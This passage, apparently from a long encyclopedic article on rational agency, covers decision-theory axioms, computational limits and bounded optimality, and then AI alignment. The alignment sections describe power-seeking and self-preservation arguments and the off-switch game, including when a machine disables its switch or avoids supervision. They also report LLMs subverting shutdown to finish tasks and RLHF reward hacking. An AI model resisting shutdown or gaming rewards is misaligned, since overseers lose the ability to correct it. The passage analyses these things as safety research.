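2. Improve two of the results by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). The gamble is now better than (0, 0).
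3. Regroup the results. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is as good as (−2, 4), and an even chance of (4, −4) or (4, 0) is as good as (4, −2).
4. So an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is better than (0, 0).

Theories that use sets of utilities generally keep independence and accept this conclusion. Lederman constructs a consistent alternative that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. Unlike the violations in Allais's examples, his theory's violations of independence do not come from the appeal of a guaranteed minimum.

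Refusing the coin toss once is easier to defend than refusing it every time, because over a hundred independent tosses the consumer would almost certainly gain both apples and oranges. An agent that expects to face many such gambles therefore has a good reason to accept the independence axiom, but that reason does not apply to a single momentous choice.

### Continuity and unbounded utility

The continuity axiom rules out outcomes so valuable that any chance of them beats everything else. Pascal's wager depends on such an outcome, because if eternal life has infinite value, any chance that God exists makes belief the better bet.

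Finite prizes cause similar trouble if there is no limit to their size. In the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the player receives 2^*n* dollars. The expected payment is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although few people would pay much to play. If extra money matters less to richer people, the problem seems to go away. For a player whose utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, the game is worth 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, the same as a certain $4. But a game whose prizes are 2^*n* units of utility brings the infinity back. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing that game has infinite expected utility, so no probability makes a chance of playing exactly as good as a modest certain prize, and continuity fails.

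Expected utility also cannot distinguish the game from a clearly better version that always pays one unit more, because both have the same infinite expectation. The philosopher Mark Colyvan suggests comparing gambles by taking the difference between their payoffs in each possible state and averaging those differences, which puts the better version ahead by one unit.

Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, is a problem for expected-utility maximisation even when all values are finite. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money the next day. When Pascal doubts this, the mugger keeps promising more, until Pascal accepts an offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If the wallet is worth *w* days to Pascal, and *p*(*N*) is his probability that the mugger will deliver *N* days, he maximises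 expected utility by handing it over when *p*(*N*) × *N* > *w*. The mugger can always find a large enough *N* unless *p*(*N*) falls at least as fast as *N* grows.

One can argue that the probability of a promise being kept should fall as fast as the promised reward grows, because larger promises deserve more doubt, but the axioms don't guarantee this. The problem can also arise without a mugger. An agent that considers every conceivable scenario may find an endless series of them, each less likely than the last but with higher stakes, and then none of its actions has a well-defined expected utility. Bostrom takes such cases as a warning that giving a superintelligent AI system a flawed decision theory could be disastrous.

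A common remedy is to put an upper limit on utility. If the limit is 100 and the wallet is worth 0.001, the agent will hand it over only if the probability that the mugger keeps his promise is above one in 100,000, however much he promises. But the agent also becomes nearly indifferent to improvements close to the limit. Suppose that rescuing a million people has a utility of 99. Rescuing all eight billion can then be worth at most 100, so the agent would rather be certain of rescuing the million than have a 98% chance of rescuing everyone. Raising the limit reduces this problem but lowers the probability the mugger needs.

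A limit does not guarantee that a best course of action exists, either. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* by acting at step *t*, with no discount for delay. Waiting one more step always increases the reward available, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

Some philosophers would instead treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This is risky for an agent that faces many unlikely dangers. If it ignores any probability below one in a million, and each of ten million machines has a one-in-two-million chance of a breach, it will ignore the risk to every machine even though the expected number of breaches is five.

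### Causal and evidential expectation

Theorists who accept all the axioms still disagree about how to calculate expected utility. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the world when assigning probabilities to outcomes, whereas causal decision theory counts only the action's effects.

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for evidential and causal decision theory. A very reliable predictor has placed $1,000 in an open box. It has also placed $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take the closed box alone. Otherwise, the closed box is empty. The player may take the closed box alone or both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation gives $990,000 for taking the closed box alone and $11,000 for taking both. On the causal calculation, taking both is worth $1,000 more in either case, because the player's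 choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. A player who makes either choice can claim to maximise expected utility and so satisfy Russell and Norvig's definition.

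## Agents with limited computing power

Expected utility and its rivals all assume that the agent can work out its answer before it has to act, as does Russell and Norvig's definition. Read literally, their definition requires the agent to take the best action at every moment given its percepts so far, with no allowance for the time it takes to find that action. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move in any position, but it would run out of time in tournament games and lose.

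### The cost of an exact answer

In the host-isolation example, the program updates one probability and compares two numbers. Planning in a POMDP takes far more computation, because the best action now depends on what the agent might observe later and how it would respond. If a sensor reports "normal" or "suspicious" once a minute, there are 2^60 (about 10^18) possible sequences of reports in an hour, and a complete plan must include an action for each.

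Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Each class includes the one before. A problem is complete for NP or PSPACE if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. Most theorists think the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

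*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the difficulty of planning depends on what the agent can observe. Deciding whether an agent can achieve a given expected reward within a given number of steps is in P if the agent always sees the true state, NP-complete if it never observes anything, and PSPACE-complete if it has the partial observations of a general POMDP. Planning is harder with partial observations than with none because an agent without observations needs only one list of actions, whereas a plan that uses observations branches at every step.

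Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent most likely cannot follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while it runs, even after unlimited computation in advance.

Letting the agent occasionally see the true state makes the problem easier only in some cases. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, prove that the problem is NP-complete if the agent sees either the true state or nothing at each step, because the agent's belief then depends only on the last state it saw and what it has done since. If the agent can also receive ambiguous observations in between, the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

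Finding the exact value is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, credit this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon, who proved it both with and without discounting. With discounting, however, the agent can approximate the value by ignoring the distant future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 0.1, compared with a maximum of 10 for the whole run. The agent can then plan for just 44 steps, though even that may take far too long.

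These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and many POMDPs are much easier. They do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. OpenAI refuted that conjecture in October 2026 with a new algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that the algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general.

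A POMDP planner starts with a correct model of its environment, but AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has to learn one. It treats programs as possible models and discards those that conflict with what it has seen. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2^−*n*, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will keep producing output. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to length *l* and gives each of them time *t* per step, but its running time grows roughly as *t* × 2^*l*. A much rougher approximation has had some success in simple games, including a partially observable Pac-Man.

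Even as an ideal, AIXI gives no guidance on when to stop thinking, because its environment always waits for it to choose.

### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon made limited computation a central issue in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1955 proposal to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that is possible given the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. His best-known suggestion is satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level and considers options until one reaches it.

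Suppose a program generates plans one at a time, and each plan's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The program's utility is the quality of the plan it chooses minus 0.02 for each plan it evaluates. If it evaluates 100 plans and takes the best, it can expect a quality of about 0.99, but the evaluations subtract 2, so its expected utility is about −1.01. If it instead takes the first plan above 0.8, it can expect a quality of 0.9 and will evaluate five plans on average, so its expected utility is 0.8.

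An aspiration level of 0.8 is optimal here. When the best plan so far has quality *x*, evaluating one more brings an expected improvement of (1 − *x*)²/2, which falls below the 0.02 deducted for each evaluation once *x* exceeds 0.8. But calculating this level requires knowing how the quality of plans is distributed.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, acknowledge that researchers could calculate optimal aspiration levels for certain problems. They argue that because researchers kept the rest of the agent's design fixed, satisficing described many real decision-makers but never became a general method for designing agents.

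Simon's ideas have returned with LLM agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that such agents have to satisfice, and that people should judge an agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had. Foster adds that an agent must constantly choose how much computation, money and human attention to use in making its decisions. For example, an agent that monitors a cloud service might buy capacity and run paid diagnostic tools in response to an anomaly, and its owner might notice only after the agent has exceeded its budget. Foster therefore wants budgets that agents can reason about and that take effect before the money is spent.

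### Four things to optimise

Russell and Subramanian keep the idea of optimising but change what is optimised. They distinguish four standards:

- *Perfect rationality* optimises the action. The agent maximises expected utility at every instant, so it has no time to calculate.
- *Calculative rationality* optimises the eventual answer. The agent finally returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10^50 times too long.
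- *Metalevel rationality* optimises the computation. For each decision, the agent chooses the best combination of calculation and action, taking into account the time that the calculation uses up.
- *Bounded optimality* optimises the program. The agent runs whichever program does best among those its hardware can run.

Russell and Subramanian write that AI researchers had mostly designed calculatively rational programs and then looked for ways to speed them up. They suspect that such programs are poor starting points for finding the best program a real machine can run.

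One possible remedy is metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1971 as maximising expected utility while taking into account the utility lost by deliberating. In the host-isolation example, an inspection was worthwhile if it added a loss of less than 12, and the same reasoning applies to an extra minute of calculation. But to judge whether the extra minute is worthwhile, the program must estimate what it might conclude and how that would change its decision. This estimate also takes time, so the program should first consider whether to make it, and so on without end. Even the first step can be harder than the original problem. For example, a metalevel-rational chess program would have to find the best selection of positions to examine before each move.

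Programmers stop the regress with simple rules that often work well, such as a limit on how many moves ahead to search. Such a rule is hard to justify from a single decision, because searching other positions might have led to a better move in the same time. It has to be justified by how well a program that uses it does over many games.

### The best program for a machine

To define bounded optimality, let *M* be a machine, *L* the set of programs it can run, and *E* a set of possible environments with a probability for each. A utility function scores the whole history of what happens in an environment. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the expected score of program *l* when it runs on *M*, including the effects of any delay. A program *l** is bounded optimal if

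*V*(*l**, *M*, *E*) ≥ *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) for every program *l* in *L*

Russell and Subramanian define perfect rationality the same way, except that they compare every possible agent function, including those that no program on *M* could carry out in time.

One example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, playing chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. The memory holds 2^26 bits, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results. Nobody knows which one, but it meets the standard of doing as well as the machine allows, whereas no program can play with perfect rationality.

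Russell and Subramanian also prove that bounded-optimal programs can be constructed for one simple kind of machine. The machine has a set of rules, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following it. A program is a sequence of rules. When time runs out, the machine follows the best rule it has finished running. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If the reward falls by a fixed amount each second, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting the reward lost while it runs.

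If the deadline is random, and the machine gets a signal when it arrives, a sequence of rules can be better than any single rule. The paper gives algorithms that find the best sequence. In its example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, and there are three rules:

| Rule | Running time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
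| 3 | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

Rule 3 alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it has only a 30% chance of finishing. If the machine runs rule 1 and then rule 2, it has rule 1's answer between 2 and 7 seconds and rule 2's answer after that, so the program is worth

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

Rule 2 alone is also worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the quick first answer adds nothing with these numbers. If rule 1 had a quality of 0.3, the two-rule program would be worth 0.30 and beat any rule run alone.

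Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated mail sorter. Letters arrive at unpredictable times, and the sorter must read the postcode on each one before the next arrives. They could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower networks read more accurately. At the arrival rate that suited both designs best, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

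For more complicated machines, Russell and Subramanian propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its main version, a program qualifies if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, its worst-case score at least matches that of any other program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. A program can meet this standard without knowing its deadline in advance. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. If a signal interrupts it after *t* seconds, it needs to have finished a program designed for a deadline of at least *t*. The shortest such deadline in the series is less than 2*t*, and the runs up to and including that one take less than 4*t* in total, so a machine four times as fast is enough.

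### The designer's share of the problem

Optimising over programs spares the agent the regress of deciding how long to deliberate. The mail sorter doesn't compute how long to spend on a letter, because its designer has already fixed the order in which its networks run. The designer can spend months on that choice, which then applies to millions of letters, while the sorter has only seconds for each one.

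However, the designer's problem can be enormous. The algorithms for the mail sorter search only sequences of ready-made rules, and they require information about each rule's quality and how arrival times vary. Searching all 2^(2^26) programs is infeasible. Bounded optimality defines the program designers are looking for, but gives them no rule for when to stop looking for a better one. An agent that learns can take on part of the problem itself. Russell and Subramanian accept that if such an agent's memory is too small, it may have no stable best program and may have to keep rewriting itself.

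A more basic objection is that bounded optimality changes only the computational part of rational choice theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat limited computation as one of several problems with the theory. Allowing for it does not help people who cannot put their values on a single scale, and it gives no reason to prefer one set of values to another.

Bounded optimality escapes some of the earlier criticisms because its utility function belongs to the designer. The program need not represent utilities or have complete preferences, so it doesn't matter whether a money pump could force it to. But the designer needs a complete ranking. In the hospital example, one program might provide more hours of service while another keeps more records private, and neither is best until someone decides how much service is worth a given loss of privacy.

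The reliance on expected values is easier to give up. Russell and Subramanian use the worst case in one version of their looser standard, and a designer could also compare programs by Buchak's rule. Brice and colleagues study agents that face several possible models of the environment without knowing how probable each one is, and look for the policy whose lowest expected reward across the models is highest. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite number of steps, as is the corresponding problem for an ordinary POMDP. The objection therefore succeeds against the single scale of value but is weaker against the use of expected values.

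### Measuring trained agents

Researchers can rarely tell how close a trained agent comes to the best program its hardware could run. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) instead measures how far the agent is from perfect rationality. The loss from an action is the value of the best available action minus the value of the one taken, assuming optimal choices afterwards. In the two-square world with γ = 0.9, moving to the dirty square at once is worth 18.1. Waiting one step first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18.1 = 17.29, so the loss from waiting is 0.81.

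Qian and colleagues add up the expected losses over a run in deployment and compare the total with the average total in training. The difference can come from changes in the environment or from the agent's failure to generalise from a limited number of training runs, and they prove an upper limit for each. They also train agents in two small simulated worlds, one with a taxi and one with a cliff edge. As their theory suggested, changes in the environment made the agents less rational in deployment, while training on varied environments and using standard methods to keep the network's value estimates simple made them more rational.

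This measure depends on the true values in the deployment environment, which the agent may have had no way to learn. The man who crossed the Champs-Élysées made a terrible mistake by this standard, but none by Russell and Norvig's. Qian and colleagues deliberately choose an objective standard, partly because the training of large models is hard to inspect. That is sensible for estimating how much users will lose from an agent's actions. But a small machine running the best program it can hold may get the same score as a large machine running a bad one.

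## When the objective is wrong or uncertain

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook definition of a rational agent, has become one of its best-known critics. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he describes AI's "standard model", in which people build an optimising machine, give it a fixed objective and let it run. The machine acts as if that objective were complete and correct. If the designers left out something people value, nothing in the objective leads the machine to protect it, and a more capable machine will find more ways to sacrifice it for the objective. A harmless example is the vacuum cleaner that scores points by dumping the dirt it has collected and cleaning it up again.

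### Why an omitted value goes to an extreme

Suppose a software company lets a program divide 100 hours of engineers' time a week between new features (*x* hours) and security fixes (*y* hours). The company values the result at √*x* + √*y*, so each extra hour on either task is worth less than the one before. The best split is 50 hours each, worth about 14.1. But the designer writes only √*x* into the program's objective.

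The program gives all 100 hours to features, which is worth 10 to the company. Moving the last hour from security to features raises the program's score by √100 − √99, or about 0.05, and reduces the company's security by a full unit. The program moves it anyway because its objective gives security no weight, so even a gain of a millionth of a unit would have been enough.

Giving security the wrong weight does less damage than leaving it out. With the objective √*x* + 0.5√*y*, the program spends 20 hours on security and the company gets about 13.4. Even with a weight of 0.1, the program spends about one hour on security and the company gets 10.9. The extreme result also depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours, since otherwise the program would have no reason to cut security.

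An objective learned from people can still be wrong. Many LLM developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the LLM to get high scores from it. The reward model can predict people's choices accurately for the kinds of answer in its training data, but optimisation pushes the LLM towards other kinds, where the predictions may be wrong. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the resulting failures as decision-making with a misspecified objective. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists some results of optimising too far, including repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly incorrect answer.

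### Power as a means to most ends

A wrong objective would be more dangerous if almost every objective gave a machine reasons to resist correction. Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any objective would make self-preservation a subgoal. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual form in 2012, when he argued that some things, such as resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these things, which are mostly kinds of power.

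Gallow points out that this argument becomes trivial if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's ends, and Thorstad argues that the existing theorems from reinforcement learning do not support serious worries about catastrophe. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) tries to isolate the part of the argument that is true.

Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility as it moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. He draws its utility function at random to represent ignorance of the agent's goals. The probability distribution must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any range of utility functions, and it must give zero probability to an agent that is indifferent to everything. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

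Suppose one path leads to outcome A for certain, and another lets the agent choose A, B or C. If there are no ties, A has a one in three chance of being the agent's favourite. If it is, the paths are equally good and the agent picks at random; otherwise it takes the second path. The probability that it takes the second path is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. Tarsney proves that such an agent is always more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything the alternative does and more. If the wider range of outcomes extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

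Survival roughly fits this pattern. Destroying an agent leaves it with only one lottery over outcomes, and it could usually have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing.

However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney extends the result to some of these cases, but also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any one to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that likes everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility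 is 1/2 rather than 1/3, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

The difficulty is smaller if an agent could come close to absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any maximiser would find that attractive, unless pursuing it had serious downsides or the agent's prospects were already very good. The argument is therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of a machine that could overpower everyone else than that of one among many capable agents that limit each other's power.

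Tarsney does not prove that real AI systems will seek power. Their goals come from training and may be nothing like a random draw. The theorems assume that agents maximise expected utility, and Tarsney doubts the argument that AI systems will do so because they could otherwise be exploited. The theorems also do not establish how likely an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail. More power for one agent does not always mean less for others. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

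### Assistance games

Russell's alternative to the standard model still has the machine maximise, but changes its objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises the alternative in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In an assistance game, which expresses these principles mathematically, a person and a machine share a utility function that only the person knows.

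*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyses a very simple case involving a machine and a person. The machine is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which has a utility of 0; or defer, by proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the machine off.

Suppose an assistant program is considering deleting a folder of old files. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the owner being glad of the space, with a utility of 40, and 0.4 to the owner treasuring the files, with a utility of −30. If the owner always chooses correctly, the program's options are worth:

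- Act: 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = 12
- Stop: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24

Deferring is worth 12 more than the best alternative. It prevents the deletion in exactly the cases where the owner would regret it, just as the inspection in the host-isolation example avoided isolating a clean host. In general, the advantage of deferring to a person who never errs is

Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)}

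where *U* is the utility of the action to the person. The first term is what the machine would lose by stopping instead of deferring, here 24, and the second is what it would lose by acting, here 12. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

The machine has this incentive because the owner's choice is evidence about the objective. A switch that flipped at random would not provide it. If lightning turned the program off half the time, waiting would be worth 6, and the program would do better to act.

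This machine still maximises expected utility. It satisfies Russell and Norvig's definition, with the owner's utility as the performance measure, and averages over what the owner might want as well as what might happen. If the machine could not learn more about the objective, its uncertainty would make no difference, because it could replace the two possible utilities with their average of 12 and act on that. The uncertainty matters here because the machine can consult the owner before acting.

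### When deferring stops paying

The main objection is that the incentive to defer fades as the machine becomes more certain or the person becomes less reliable. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whichever choice is right. With the original beliefs, deferring is then worth 24(1 − ε) − 12ε = 24 − 36ε, which exceeds 12 only if ε is below one third. The margin narrows quickly as the program becomes more confident that the owner wants the files gone:

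| Probability that the owner wants deletion | Act | Defer to an owner who never errs | Program acts if the owner's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 33 | 36 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 39.3 | 39.6 | 0.75% |
| 1.00 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Sometimes the machine should not defer to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say the car should not offer the child an off switch. But people most need the switch when a machine is confident and mistaken, which is when its incentive to let them use it is weakest.

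Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Their model also leaves out other sources of information about the objective. If such sources exist, the machine might disable the switch, use them to learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

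Benavoli and colleagues extend the game to a machine that first learns the person's utilities from their choices. An earlier reformulation, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), had modelled irrational people as always choosing the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues consider this unrealistic and instead model people who mostly confuse options that are close in value. They prove that a machine with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to such a person. In 1,000 simulated games in which the machine learned from 30 error-prone choices, a machine that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, but machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

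Interrupting a person can remove a machine's reason to defer, just as human error can. If consulting the person reduces utility at all, a machine that is certain of its objective never defers, even to someone who never errs. In the file-deletion example, a reduction of 1 is enough to make the program act without asking once its confidence reaches 0.99.

To train an LLM on human preferences, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, with no option to say that they can't compare them. Someone who cares about two conflicting values may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people settle such conflicts, a machine that assumes a single utility function will treat this perfectly rational person as error-prone. If the machine is also certain of that function, it avoids supervision.

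One proposed remedy is to let people leave options unranked and have the machine learn several utility functions at once. Deferring to a rational person may then be worse than acting under some of these functions, but never under all of them. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the original game, because the machine may find deferring and acting incomparable.

### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues also consider direct instructions to shut down. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several LLMs, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A bonus for obeying may not be enough if many tasks remain. If obeying earns 100 and each completed task earns 10, a machine with eleven tasks left scores more by disobeying, and a larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed.

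One proposal is a strict order of priority. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction. Such an ordering violates the continuity axiom, so this machine, unlike the one in the original off-switch game, is not an expected-utility maximiser in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

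Strict priority suits shutdown because the instruction is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. It works badly for broader rules. A machine that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues leave implementing their system to future work. They also accept Garber and colleagues' objection that the guarantees for assistance games can fail when the machine and the person hold different beliefs about the world.

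### Quantilizers: limiting the optimisation

Another approach is to assume the objective will be wrong and limit how hard the machine pursues it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that does this. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution.

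Taylor's example of a wrong objective is a program that maximises its winnings on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. Suppose it has 100 possible strategies, all equally likely in the base distribution. One would cause a crash that does 1,000 units of harm, but it is also the most profitable. The expected harm is:

- 1,000 for a maximiser, which always picks that strategy
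- 10 for a program that samples from the base distribution
- 100 for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, which picks one of the ten most profitable strategies

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. Taylor also proves that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm within this limit.

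A similar argument applies to faulty rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that explores every state and then settles in one picked at random from those with high observed reward. If 100 states are truly good and a broken sensor makes one other state look even better, a maximiser always chooses that state, while this agent chooses it only one time in 101.

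A quantilizer's protection is only as good as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Repeated choices also increase the risk. In the stock-market example, a quantilizer that makes ten independent choices has about a 65% chance of causing at least one crash, compared with 10% for the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when the base distribution's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

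Quantilizing does not necessarily prevent power-seeking either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses. If the base distribution covers everything a machine could do, rather than what people normally do, many of the top-ranked plans may involve gaining power. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

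RLHF already uses a related method. Developers penalise the LLM for moving away from its original behaviour, and they measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, where the LLM gets high scores from the reward model without giving better answers. However, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that the penalty also excludes some good policies, and proposes training the reward model to be pessimistic instead.

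Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this kind of pessimism. For an answer whose reward *r* is uncertain, they use

−β log E[e^(−*r*/β)]

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10 and β = 5, the answer counts as 2.8 instead of the average of 5, so a certain reward of 4 beats it. A very large β brings the value close to the average, and a very small one brings it close to the worst case. For a single choice, this gives the same ranking as maximising the expected value of −e^(−*r*/β), so a pessimistic machine can still be an expected-utility maximiser. It uses uncertainty as a reason to avoid an action, whereas the machine in the off-switch game uses it as a reason to ask.

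### Norms for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target at all. People's preferences depend on their values and circumstances, and change over time. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of someone's current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways, and expected utility theory does not specify which changes are legitimate.

They propose aligning each AI system with norms for its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. The assistant should not presume to know exactly what its user wants. When a choice is hard, it should help the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It should let the user's values develop without manipulation, and refuse requests to harm others.

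Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. They also argue that when a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its norms. For example, most users might enjoy an LLM that writes copyrighted stories, and a system that counted their preferences would write them, whereas a negotiated norm could give copyright holders a veto.

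Norms can prevent some of the extreme choices an incomplete objective leads to. If a norm required the software company's program to spend at least 30 hours on security, the program would split the time 70 to 30. That split is worth about 13.8 to the company, close to the best possible 14.1, although the objective still ignores security. But someone has to think of the norm, whereas a quantilizer limits harms nobody has anticipated.

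One objection is that people may not agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use norms people *would* agree on, that disagreement matters little when a system barely affects outsiders, and that agreeing on principles is easier than agreeing on one scale for ranking every outcome. The last point is persuasive, but the appeal to hypothetical agreement is less so because it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what people would have accepted.

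Teaching an LLM norms instead of preferences changes what raters judge, but if developers use a reward model of those judgments, the LLM can still learn to exploit errors in the reward model. It therefore needs some protection against optimising too hard for the raters' judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not rule out expected-utility maximisers as a safe design, and accept that uncertainty about the objective might remove the dangerous incentives.

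## Testing whether an AI system maximises expected utility

A wrong objective is most dangerous in a machine that maximises it, so it matters whether present AI systems maximise anything. Watching a system cannot settle this if its utility may depend on the whole history of what it perceives and does. Take any program, and for each complete history *h* let

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is one the program might take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

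The program always scores 1 and nothing can score higher, so it maximises the expected value of *U*.

This is the triviality objection. A function like *U* can be written for a vacuum cleaner that pushes at a wall forever as easily as for a chess champion. Writing *U* down requires already knowing what the program would do in every situation, so describing the program as a maximiser of *U* adds no new predictions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which every outcome has the same utility and every policy is therefore optimal.

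### Giving the claim some content

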